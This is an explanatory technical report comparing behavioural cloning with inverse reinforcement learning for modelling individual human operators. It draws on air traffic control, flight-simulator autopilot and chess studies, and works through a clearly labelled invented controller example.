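# Imitation learning and reward learning for modelling individual human operators

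## Modelling one operator: the task and the two kinds of learning

An operator model is a computer model of how people control a machine or a process. Most operator models describe a typical pilot, driver, plant operator or air traffic controller. A personal model describes one person. Engineers fit it to a record of that person's actions or judgements to predict what they would do in a given situation. A group model pools data from several people. These operators control hazardous systems, so a wrong prediction can cause harm.

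There are two main ways to build a personal model. Imitation learning copies the person's recorded actions. Reward learning estimates a numerical score that represents what the person is trying to achieve, then derives behaviour from that score. Some engineers combine the two.

The reason to model operators individually is that competent operators do the same job differently. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, gives an example from flying. One pilot keeps a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle, since more speed means more lift, while another does it with regular small movements of the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. A model fitted to their pooled data could easily blend the two techniques into one that neither pilot uses.

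### What the model is for

The least demanding use is predicting the operator's next action, for instance in a tool that alerts a supervisor when an operator acts out of character. The operator stays in control, so the model only makes predictions in situations the operator has brought about, and an error at one moment does not carry over to the next. The model does need to give good probabilities, because the most likely action alone is not enough to identify unusual behaviour. If an operator turns traffic left seven times in ten, a model that always predicts "left" is right 70% of the time but useless for judging whether a right turn is unusual.

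A tool that proposes solutions is useful only if the operator accepts them. One plausible way to gain acceptance is through conformance, which is how closely the system's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. For advice, the operator's considered choice matters more than the spread of their behaviour, because the tool should not reproduce their slips.

An engineer who tests a new procedure on a simulated controller wants the simulation to include slips, hesitations and day-to-day variation, because the procedure has to work despite them. The simulated controller's actions must also determine the situations it faces next. A test under that condition is called a closed-loop test, and it is much harder to pass than a test of next-action prediction, because a small error can lead to a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next error is likely to be larger. A gap between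 the situations in the training data and those the model encounters in use is called distribution shift.

In shared control, the person and the automation control the machine together. The model has to infer the person's intention early enough to help, and its mistakes affect how a real vehicle moves. A measure of the model's uncertainty is probably essential, so that the automation can defer to the person when the prediction is poor.

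The researchers who first built such models also had training in mind. Bratko and Šuc, in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Operator's Skill*, list passing one operator's skill on to others, operator training, and mechanising or improving the skill as uses. On *Behavioural Cloning*, a University of New South Wales project page, the researchers suggest that airlines could use the technique to identify unsuitable candidates early, because training a Boeing 747 pilot is expensive. People have to be able to read a model used for teaching, so an accurate but opaque predictor is of little use to a trainee.

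So no single score can rank operator models. The model that best predicts an operator's next action may work poorly as a stand-in for that operator, and a model that works well as a stand-in may give bad advice.

### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score.

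*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the *state*, s, as a minimal set of variables that, together with the future control inputs, determines the system's future regardless of how the system got there. For two aircraft, the state would include their positions, altitudes, headings and speeds. An *action*, a, is whatever the operator does to the system, such as moving a stick or telling a pilot to turn. Roboticists also call it an input or a control. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory in which the operator chose the actions.

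A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Control engineers often use the word for a rule that returns a single action, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) does. A model of a person needs the probabilities because people do not always act the same way in the same situation. A person's consistency is how often they do.

A *reward function*, r(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state. Put these pieces together with a rule for how the system moves, P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and the result is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, with no further help from the past. The usual aim in such a process is a policy that maximises the expected total of rewards over time,

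E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Control engineers more often minimise a cost or "performance index", which is the same idea with the sign reversed.

These definitions don't quite fit human data. The recorded state seldom includes everything the person knew. A controller may have turned an aircraft because of a telephone call that no radar log contains, which makes the controller look less consistent than they were. People also react late to surprises and early to things they expect, so the state at the moment of an action is often not the state that prompted it. Sammut and his co-workers, who recorded pilots in a simulator, saw no way to identify the true stimulus, so they paired each action with the state a short, fixed time earlier. This was a workable guess, but it builds an assumption about reaction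 time into every record.

### Three meanings of "learning from reward"

The phrase covers three procedures, and they make very different use of the operator.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations. The modeller assumes that the operator acted more or less well by their own standards, and searches for a reward function under which the recorded actions are good choices. A planning or reinforcement learning algorithm can then derive a policy from the estimated reward function.

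The operator's judgements are another source of evidence. The operator picks the better of two solutions to the same problem, or rates a solution on a scale, and the modeller fits a reward function that reproduces the answers. The modeller can ask about emergencies the operator has never handled, but a preference given at a desk may not match what the operator would do under pressure. In this report, "reward learning" covers both this method and inverse reinforcement learning, because both estimate a reward function from a person's behaviour or judgements.

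Engineers can also design the reward themselves, without learning it from the operator, and train an agent to maximise it. Schoellig and colleagues count the reward function among the things that a standard reinforcement learning method needs before learning starts. An early example is BOXES, a program that Michie and Chambers published in 1968 and that Sammut and Michie (1991) describe in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*. BOXES learned to keep a hinged pole upright on a moving cart. It divided the possible states into boxes, stored "push left" or "push right" in each, and revised its choices after every failure. Sammut and Michie pooled the results of many learning runs and simplified them into a rule with the same logical structure as one derived from the equations of motion. The rule contains no information about how any person balances a pole. An agent trained on a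 designed reward resembles a given operator only as far as the engineers happened to include what that operator cares about.

Imitation learning here means learning a policy directly from demonstrations. Some sources use the term more broadly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, divides it into direct replication of behaviour and the learning of hidden objectives from demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues likewise put inverse reinforcement learning in their chapter on imitation. This grouping makes sense for a roboticist, who wants a robot to do what the expert did and works from demonstrations in either case. But it hides the distinction that matters most for modelling a person, between copying what someone did and estimating what they wanted. The basic form of imitation learning in the narrower sense is behavioural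 cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the operator's next action from the situation.

### How the two approaches began

Inferring objectives is the older idea. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes down a performance index and computes the control law that minimises it. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, reversed the problem by starting from an optimal policy and looking for the index or indices that would lead to it. They found methods for some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, then gave a complete analysis for linear systems with constant coefficients and one control variable, where the control law is linear and acts on measurable states, and the index is built from squares and products of the variables. Within that class, a stable control law is optimal for some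 index exactly when its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means the feedback must reduce, and never amplify, the effect of variations in the system's components.

The restrictions make the algebra tractable, and without them the claim that an operator optimises something would be empty. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) pointed out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* that a free choice of loss function can make any control system "optimal", even an unstable one.

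Obermayer and Muckler, working under contract to NASA, adopted Kalman's limits and applied the method to people. The task was manual tracking, in which a person watches an error on a display and moves a control to cancel it. They ran no new experiments. They took equations that others had already fitted to human tracking, dropped the reaction delay, which the theory could not accommodate, and solved for the weights in the performance index. There were too few equations to recover every weight, so they fixed the weight on control effort at 1 and ignored cross-products between variables. In the simplest case two numbers describe the behaviour: K, the strength of the response to an error, and a, the speed with which the response settles. The weight on squared error is then

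Q = K(K + 2a).

With a = 1, a person with K = 2 behaves as if squared error mattered 8 times as much as squared effort, and a person with K = 4 behaves as if it mattered 24 times as much.

In more complex cases some of the weights were negative, which taken literally means that the operator preferred larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler thought it likelier that the published equations left out information the operators had used, or that people were minimising something other than squares. They reasonably called the data inconclusive, since there was generally one subject per condition. Their comment on individuals has held up better. They suggested that subjects with the same task may be optimising on different bases, because the instructions conveyed only a vague wish for small errors. Experimenters would be studying "various different subjects doing various different tasks at their own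 whimsy" until they conveyed the goal more precisely.

Machine learning researchers developed behavioural cloning a quarter of a century later to capture skills that people can show but cannot describe. Sammut's example is operating a container crane, whose load swings on a rope. Some operators did much better than their colleagues and automatic systems but could not explain how. Sammut credits Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie with the first demonstration of cloning, in 1990, again on pole balancing.

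Two years later, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) moved to a flight simulator in *Learning to Fly*. They logged a person's control actions, used a program to induce decision trees (nested if-then tests) from the log, and ran the resulting rules as an autopilot. Three people each flew the same seven-stage plan 30 times, from take-off to landing, which gave about 90,000 records. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot, partly to simplify the learning task and partly because the pilots flew the plan in different ways. Each autopilot had 28 trees, with one for elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps at every stage. The program also divided the control movements into different steps for each pilot, to preserve differences in style. One pilot's take-off rule was roughly to pull back on the stick once the aircraft was moving, then level the stick when the nose was 4 degrees up.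 The built-in delay carried the nose on to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually reached.

These were personal models, but the researchers judged them mainly as autopilots. They pruned each tree until it could no longer control the aircraft and kept the smallest version that still worked. An autopilot could pass that test while flying rather unlike its pilot, and to some extent this happened. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reports a "clean-up effect" in which pruning removed the pilots' inconsistent actions and lapses of attention, and the clones flew very smoothly. This is useful if the model is meant to advise the pilot, but it is a defect if the model is meant to stand in for the pilot.

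Bain and Sammut also observed that the cloned rules linked situations to actions without representing goals, and that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. Others in the same circle had begun to look for these goals. Bratko (1997) wanted to understand an operator's strategy in terms of goals, subgoals and plans, and Bratko and Šuc describe work on extracting an operator's subconscious subgoals from recorded control traces.

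### A running example

The small invented case below provides common data for comparing the approaches. An air traffic controller sees two aircraft on converging paths and has to turn one of them, using either a wide turn, A, or a narrow turn, B. Turn A leaves more separation between the aircraft but makes the detour longer. The size of this trade-off depends on the geometry of the encounter, which is the state. The choice of turn is the action. Distances are in nautical miles.

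| Geometry | Extra separation with A | Extra detour with A | Controller's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | A 30 times, B 10 times |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A 36 times, B 4 times |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | none |

The controller has met geometries 1 and 2 forty times each, and has never met geometry 3.

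## The case for copying the operator's actions

The controller in the running example chose the wide turn in 30 of 40 encounters with geometry 1. The natural forecast for the next such encounter is a 75% chance of a wide turn, which doesn't require knowing why the controller prefers wide turns. Supporters of copying want to build the whole operator model from forecasts like this.

Supporters of copying argue that the record of an operator's actions already contains the operator's aims. *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robots that drive among pedestrians, gives the usual argument that demonstrated behaviour implicitly encodes the task's objectives, so a policy that reliably reproduces the expert's actions should lead to behaviour like the expert's. In *Personalized Automation for Air Traffic Control using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), van Rooijen argued that machine learning can adapt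 to different controllers' preferences without full knowledge of how they reach their decisions. This is most useful where operators cannot explain their skill, as with Sammut's crane drivers.

Copying is also simpler in practice. Deriving a policy from a learned reward function usually takes a simulator. Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that imitation methods that add reinforcement learning need a great deal of interaction with the environment, which can be risky on physical systems and expensive in simulation. A cloned policy can be trained from the recording alone, without letting a half-trained program experiment with aircraft.

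The third argument is that copying keeps habits and mistakes that a model of a rational agent would leave out. Chess provides good evidence, because online platforms record every move and programs that play far better than people already exist. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well two strong programs predict human moves. Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, matched 33–41% of them. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Stronger versions of Stockfish predicted even weak players' moves better than weakened versions did.

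The researchers then trained Maia, a network of the same type as Leela, on human games to predict the next human move. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to almost 53%, depending on the skill of the players, and it predicted both good moves and large mistakes better than Leela did. When Maia searched a few continuations before choosing a move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Individual players have recognisable habits too. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang et al., 2020) adapted Maia to single players. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the personal models identified the player 98% of the time, and they could also identify players from their mistakes alone. However, Maia does not reproduce every human bias. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia prefers captures and checks, as people do, but that people are more reluctant than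 Leela to move pieces backwards and Maia is not.

The chess results count against predicting a person with an agent built to win, but they are weaker evidence against reward learning, since nobody estimated Stockfish's or Leela's goal from the players. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a benchmark for personalised automated driving, compares the two approaches directly. Behavioural cloning scored 0.6811 for similarity to the driver's own style, and inverse reinforcement learning scored 0.6591. This is mild support for copying at best, because the gap is small and the benchmark's own method beat both with 0.7055.

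### Behavioural cloning step by step

Cloning starts with a recording of states and actions. The modeller splits the demonstrations into pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, and treats each pair as an independent example. The pairs are not independent when the operator is carrying out a plan, but assuming that they are turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning. If the log includes only the moments when the operator acts, a model can learn from it which command the operator gives, but not when the operator prefers to wait.

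Next the modeller chooses the inputs, which should include whatever the operator responded to. For the invented controller, it might be enough to use two numbers, the extra separation and the extra detour that come with turn A.

From these inputs the model calculates a score for each action, z_A and z_B. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

π(A | s) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)).

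The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives each turn a 50% probability, and a difference of 1.1 in favour of A raises A's probability to 75%.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*. For N recorded decisions this is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the operator actually took. An action to which the model gave 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 10% adds 2.30. If the operator does something that the model treats as impossible, the loss is infinite. Minimising the loss is the same as choosing the model under which the recorded actions are most probable.

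In geometry 1, let p be the probability of turn A. The loss is −(30 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p))/40, and its slope is zero where 30/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75. The same calculation for geometry 2 gives 36/40, or 0.90. The clone's predictions are simply the controller's own frequencies, and a model that is too confident pays for it:

| Probability given to A in geometry 1 | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
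| 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |

Even the best value leaves a loss of 0.56, because the controller varies in ways the inputs do not explain. There is nothing to count for geometry 3.

A modeller can do all this by hand when there are two geometries. When the input is an image or a panel of instruments, a neural network calculates the scores, and gradient descent changes the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

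The last step is to test the clone on a session not used in training. Randomly selected moments make a poor test because moments a few seconds apart are nearly identical, and some would end up in both the training and test sets. Testing on a separate session also shows whether the person's habits last. If the controller met geometry 1 ten times on another day and chose each turn five times, the clone's loss on that session would be 0.84, worse than the 0.69 from giving each turn a probability of one half, and the modeller would know that something had changed.

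### Variable people and recent events

A clone that outputs only the likeliest action would choose A every time in both geometries. It would match 66 of the 80 recorded decisions (82.5%) but never make a narrow turn. A clone that samples its actions from the fitted probabilities would match the controller only about 72% of the time, but over many encounters it would make narrow turns as often as the controller does. Counting matches therefore favours the less accurate model of the controller. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) avoids this by comparing the whole distribution of a player's moves on the board with the model's.

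Predicting a single action is a bigger problem when the action is continuous, such as a heading. The model is then usually trained to minimise squared error, which leads it to predict the average. If an operator avoids an obstacle by turning 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half, the average is straight ahead. *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (2026) similarly criticises models of individual drivers, because people react gently on some occasions and aggressively on others, and a single regression smooths out both extremes. A common alternative is a network that outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. This captures how much the operator varies, but the curve still peaks between the two turns. Dividing the headings into bins, each with its own probability, can represent both turns.

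Some of the apparent variation disappears when the model's input includes recent events as well as the current situation. An operator who has just slowed one aircraft may be about to turn another behind it, and a snapshot doesn't show that plan. Santana suggests giving the model the last few observations, or using a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of the past. Chess is a hard test of this idea because the board position already contains nearly everything that determines what can happen next. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg still raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points when they added each player's last six moves, most likely because those moves contain clues to what the player is planning or attending to.

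Giving a model the operator's history can also mislead it. If a log has an entry every second, the operator's next action is nearly always the same as the last. A model can score well by repeating the last action while missing every change, which researchers call the copycat problem. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned controller for agile flight copied the last velocity command, and when the engineers withheld that command, the model relied on the measured velocity instead. One remedy is to give more weight in training to the moments when the action changes.

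### An experiment with twelve simulated controllers

In *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (2020), van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues at Delft University of Technology applied behavioural cloning to individual people doing simulated air traffic control. Controllers often don't use decision aids, so the researchers wanted advice with high conformance, meaning that it closely matches how the person would act. Modelling each person separately is worthwhile only if people are consistent enough to copy and differ enough from one another.

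The twelve participants were university staff and students. Some had only taken part in earlier experiments, and the most experienced had attended a five-day course. Each controlled traffic in four 20-minute runs, with ten planned conflicts per run. All aircraft flew at the same altitude, without wind or radio calls. Participants could change an aircraft's heading or speed, or send it directly to its exit point.

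Each time a participant gave a command, the software saved it with an image called a solution space diagram. The diagram shows the headings and speeds available to one aircraft as a ring, with low speeds towards the centre. Triangular zones cover the combinations that would bring the aircraft within 5 nautical miles of another, and combinations outside the zones are safe. A zone is red if the two aircraft would be closest in less than a minute, orange for one to two minutes and grey for longer. The diagram shows both the conflict and the possible solutions, so the researchers did not have to decide by hand which features of the traffic mattered.

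Three convolutional neural networks modelled each participant, one for each part of the decision. These networks slide small filters across an image to pick out edges and shapes. As in the procedure above, they had a softmax output and a cross-entropy loss. They were trained on the first three runs and tested on the fourth. The log covers only moments when someone gave a command, so the networks can predict which command a person gives but not whether they would give one.

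Plain accuracy would have flattered any model that always predicted a participant's favourite command, so the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. For two options, A and B, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN are the numbers of correct predictions of A and B, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong predictions of A and B. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is wrong every time. In the running example, the model that always predicts A is 82.5% accurate, but its MCC counts as 0 because it never predicts B. Suppose a model with better inputs correctly predicted 60 of the 66 wide turns and 10 of the 14 narrow ones. Its accuracy would be only a little higher, at 87.5%, but its MCC would be 0.59.

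On the fourth run, the personal models achieved these scores:

| Part of the decision | Options | Mean MCC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | left or right, faster or slower | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Magnitude | a few broad bins, such as 10 to 45 degrees | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Type | heading, speed or direct to exit | 0.52 | 0.21 |

These are respectable scores for about 40 conflicts per person, but most models scored above 0.95 on their training data, which is a sign of overfitting.

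Van Rooijen and colleagues tested each model on the other participants' runs to find out whether the models were personal. Participant 1's model averaged 0.72 on that participant's own test run and 0.37 on everyone else's. Four other models also did best on their own participant. The remaining seven scored about equally well on all participants' runs, which suggests they had learned little that was specific to one person.

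The researchers also trained five group models on random mixtures of everyone's data. The personal models beat them by 0.08 on average (standard deviation 0.10, p = 0.02). Participant 1 gained most, at 0.20. Participants 4 and 8 gained nothing or did worse, possibly because they changed strategy in the last run. Each group model had only as much training data as one personal model, so the comparison is a fair test of whether it matters whose data the model learns from. It doesn't show whether a group model trained on all the data, about twelve times as much, would have beaten the personal ones.

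Participants with higher consistency scores had better models, with a correlation of 0.75. For type and direction, the score was the share of commands that went to the person's most common choice. The researchers did not measure how often people acted the same way in the same situation. Someone who always turned northbound aircraft left and westbound aircraft right would be perfectly predictable, yet with equal traffic would score 0.5, the lowest possible for two options. The correlation shows that people who used a narrow range of commands were easier to predict, but it is weaker evidence about consistency in the ordinary sense.

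Planning was probably part of what the models missed. Some participants thought several steps ahead, for example by steering an aircraft towards a distant conflict to solve a nearby one. A diagram of a single moment cannot represent this, and the researchers recommended adding a recurrent network to give the model a memory of earlier commands. They did not test whether participants would accept the models' advice.

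### From bins to exact headings

Advice to turn right by 10 to 45 degrees leaves the controller to find a safe heading within that range. In a follow-up thesis at Delft, *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, Kloosterman (2022) changed the network to output one exact heading and speed, then improved its design by trying variations one at a time.

Kloosterman generated the data with a conflict-resolution algorithm, using two settings to stand in for two controllers, because Covid restrictions and the amount of data needed ruled out an experiment with people. The "reactive" setting acted 2.5 minutes before a loss of separation and aimed for twice the required distance. The "proactive" setting acted 5 minutes before and aimed for 1.5 times that distance. Each setting supplied about 10,000 conflicts, some 250 times as many as each Delft participant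 had faced.

The new design roughly halved the spread of the errors. The middle half of the heading errors spanned 3.9 degrees for the reactive setting, down from 7.8, and 2.9 degrees for the proactive setting, down from 5.6. When Kloosterman reversed the direction of the controlled traffic, which produced conflicts with unfamiliar geometry, the spread for the reactive setting rose to 10.7 degrees.

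Kloosterman concluded that exact outputs outperform bins in these simulations, mainly because the errors were narrower than the earlier bins. But the earlier networks had to predict people, while these predicted an algorithm, which is more consistent. The result shows that a network can learn precise resolutions from the diagram when the source is regular and the data plentiful. Kloosterman acknowledged that it is not guaranteed to hold for human data. A single exact output also cannot avoid the averaging problem when a real controller sometimes turns left and sometimes right.

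### Reproducing errors

A common objection to cloning is that the copy cannot do better than the operator. The method treats every recorded action as correct, but Santana notes that demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, so even a perfect imitation may perform badly. This is a serious fault if the aim is to control the system, as when an engineer wants to automate the separation of aircraft without reproducing a controller's bad habits.

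A model that predicts or simulates an operator has to reproduce that operator's errors. If a controller misjudges one encounter in ten, a model that never does so is wrong about that controller one time in ten. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) adapts a shared chess model to single players and describes its target as a "flawed, human value function". *Maia-2* (2024), which describes the shared model used there, reports that the model's largest improvement over the original Maia was on blunders and errors. A clone also makes errors of its own, which can compound when it acts in a closed loop. One remedy is to ask the operator what they would have done in the situations the clone reaches.

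A copy can also sometimes perform better than its operator. Bain and Sammut's cloned autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots they copied once pruning had removed the pilots' occasional lapses. After training a probabilistic clone, engineers can sample from its probabilities to simulate the controller, slips included, or use its most likely action as the basis for advice. Using the most likely action removes only errors that are rarer than the right action. If a controller habitually turns aircraft too late, the late turn is the most likely action, so the clone will recommend it.

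The reply is therefore strong for prediction and simulation but much weaker for advice, because we cannot identify the operator's considered choices from frequencies alone. The ten narrow turns in geometry 1 may have been slips or sensible responses to something the log didn't record, and the clone gives the narrow turn a probability of 25% in either case.

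## The case for inferring the operator's goals

A clone estimates how likely the controller is to make a narrow turn, but doesn't explain why. Supporters of reward learning want to infer the reason because it may still hold when the situation changes. Suppose the controller makes wide turns to keep aircraft apart. A faster type of aircraft or a newly closed area changes which turn does that best, but probably not how much the controller cares about separation. A planning program can use an estimate of that goal to work out what the controller would do in the new situation, while a clone's prediction is based only on the controller's past actions.

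The case for inferring an operator's goals depends on goals being more compact and more stable than actions. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, called the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues make the same case for drivers in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. People going to different places have similar ideas about what makes a good route, so trips to one destination help predict trips to another.

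Economists have long made this argument too. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark. It had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what buyers wanted from a car under the existing tax, then calculated what those buyers would do under other taxes.

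Neither assumption is guaranteed. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route preferences for Google Maps, has 360 million parameters, so it is not compact. Nigam, Choi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Aviation and Future Outlooks*, agree that rewards transfer better than policies, but warn that a learned reward may still work only in settings similar to those in the demonstrations.

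### From optimal behaviour to a soft choice rule

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from a policy they assumed to be optimal and worked out every reward function that would make it so. These always include a useless one that gives every action zero reward, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the operator's action beats the next best one by the widest total margin.

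Margins are a problem when modelling real people. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a later method of this type has the same difficulty, since there may be no reward function that makes imperfect behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The controller in the running example chose A 30 times and B 10 times in the same geometry, so no reward function can make every choice strictly better than the alternative.

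Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a different route, using features. A feature is a measurable quantity that the operator might care about, such as separation or detour, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + …

If a policy produces the same expected total of every feature as the operator, it gets the same expected reward, whatever weights the reward function gives those features. Abbeel and Ng could therefore match an expert's performance without finding the expert's true reward function. This is good enough for automating a task but less satisfactory for modelling a person, because many different policies can produce the same totals.

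Ziebart and colleagues chose among them with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that still matches the totals. The model then shows no preference that the totals don't require. The probability of a whole trajectory, ζ, comes out as

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z,

where f_ζ stands for the trajectory's feature totals, θ for the weights, and Z for the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This holds when actions have certain outcomes.) Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

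For a single decision this gives a soft choice rule:

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) / Σ exp(r(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. It is the softmax function from behavioural cloning, with rewards in place of scores. The operator usually takes the better action, but takes the worse one more often as the two get closer in value.

Economists derived the same rule from different assumptions about people. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' account, the person always picks the best action, but part of the reward varies from one occasion to the next and only the person can see it. In the machine learning account, the person gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. The economists' account seems more natural for a controller, who often knows things that aren't in the log.

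### Solving for the controller's weights

The invented controller's reward needs two weights, m for each mile of extra separation and d for each mile of extra detour. The advantage of turn A over turn B is m times the extra separation minus d times the extra detour. Under the soft choice rule, that advantage equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. The odds were 30 to 10 in geometry 1 and 36 to 4 in geometry 2, so

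2m − 2d = ln 3

3m − d = ln 9.

The solution is m ≈ 0.82 and d ≈ 0.27, so the controller will accept about three miles of detour for one mile of separation. In geometry 3, turn A offers one extra mile of separation for three of detour. Its advantage is 0.82 − 3 × 0.27, which is zero before rounding, so the model predicts a wide turn 50% of the time.

With more features, a computer finds the weights in small steps. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the direction of each step comes from a simple subtraction, the operator's total for each feature minus the model's expected total. For detour the sign is reversed here, because d counts against an action. These are the totals over the 80 recorded decisions:

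| | Extra separation (miles) | Extra detour (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 168 | 96 |
| Model with m = 0, d = 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Model with m = 0.82, d = 0.27 | 168 | 96 |

With both weights at zero, the model picks each turn half the time, and its totals for both features are too low. Changing each weight by 0.01 times the difference in its feature's total gives m = 0.68 and d = −0.36, as though the controller liked detours. With these weights, the model makes too many wide turns and its detours total 108 miles, so the next step raises d. The steps continue until both of the model's totals match the controller's.

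Logistic regression is behavioural cloning with a weighted sum of the inputs as its score. When the inputs are extra separation and extra detour, its formula, data and loss are identical to those of reward learning, so it also predicts 50% for geometry 3. The clone in the previous section could not make that prediction because it counted each geometry separately. Assuming that the weights on a mile of separation and a mile of detour stay the same in every geometry makes the prediction possible. A modeller can build that assumption into either method.

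Nor does the reward settle whether the ten narrow turns in geometry 1 were slips, since the weights would be the same either way.

### Planning several steps ahead

The two methods part when an action matters mainly for what it leads to. Reward learning handles this with soft value iteration, which works backwards from the future:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

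π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of taking an action now and then continuing as the model predicts. V is the value of being in a state. The computer starts with a guess for V, calculates Q for every state and action, uses Q to update V, and repeats until the values stop changing. Ordinary value iteration sets V to the value of the best action. The soft version also gives the other actions some weight, because the person might take them.

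Suppose that in geometry 1 the authorities close an area beyond the wide turn, so an aircraft that makes that turn must fly four more miles to get around it. With γ = 1, those miles lower the wide turn's value by 4 × 0.27, or about 1.10, which cancels its advantage of ln 3. The predicted probability of a wide turn falls from 75% to 50%. A clone whose inputs describe only the turn still predicts 75%. An engineer could correct the clone by adding the four miles to the detour by hand, but a planner makes this kind of correction automatically, including for consequences several decisions away.

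If there are two ways around the closed area, each four miles longer, the soft value of reaching it rises by ln 2 and the wide turn's probability becomes 67%. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In their example, three equally good routes join two places, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a third of the probability, while a model that compares only the best outcome of each action gives 50%, 25% and 25%. The maximum-entropy result is sensible if the routes are distinct. If two of them differ only by a side street, a driver may think of them as one, and the model will give them too much probability.

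To learn the weights in a problem like this, the computer has to plan again each time it changes them. It finds the policy for the current weights, works out how often that policy would visit each state, adds up the features over those visits and compares the totals with the operator's. Reward learning therefore takes much more computation than cloning.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that when outcomes are random, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, because the uncertainty itself adds entropy. Causal entropy avoids this by counting only the randomness in the person's choices. It is the right version for modelling a controller, because wind and pilots' reaction times make the aircraft's movements partly random.

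Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, described any route. The researchers trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Given the start and destination, the model predicted a most likely route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

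In later work they added information such as congestion and time of day, and compared the model with Markov models, which predict the choice at each junction from past frequencies. The learned reward matched 82.6% of the distance and the best Markov model 62.5%. Even the fastest route, which involves no learning from the drivers, matched 72.5%. This is good evidence that goals help to predict long sequences of choices when the destination is known. It is weaker evidence against cloning in general, because the Markov models were much simpler than a modern neural network. The results also come from a single model of the pooled drivers, although the researchers suggested that the method could be personalised.

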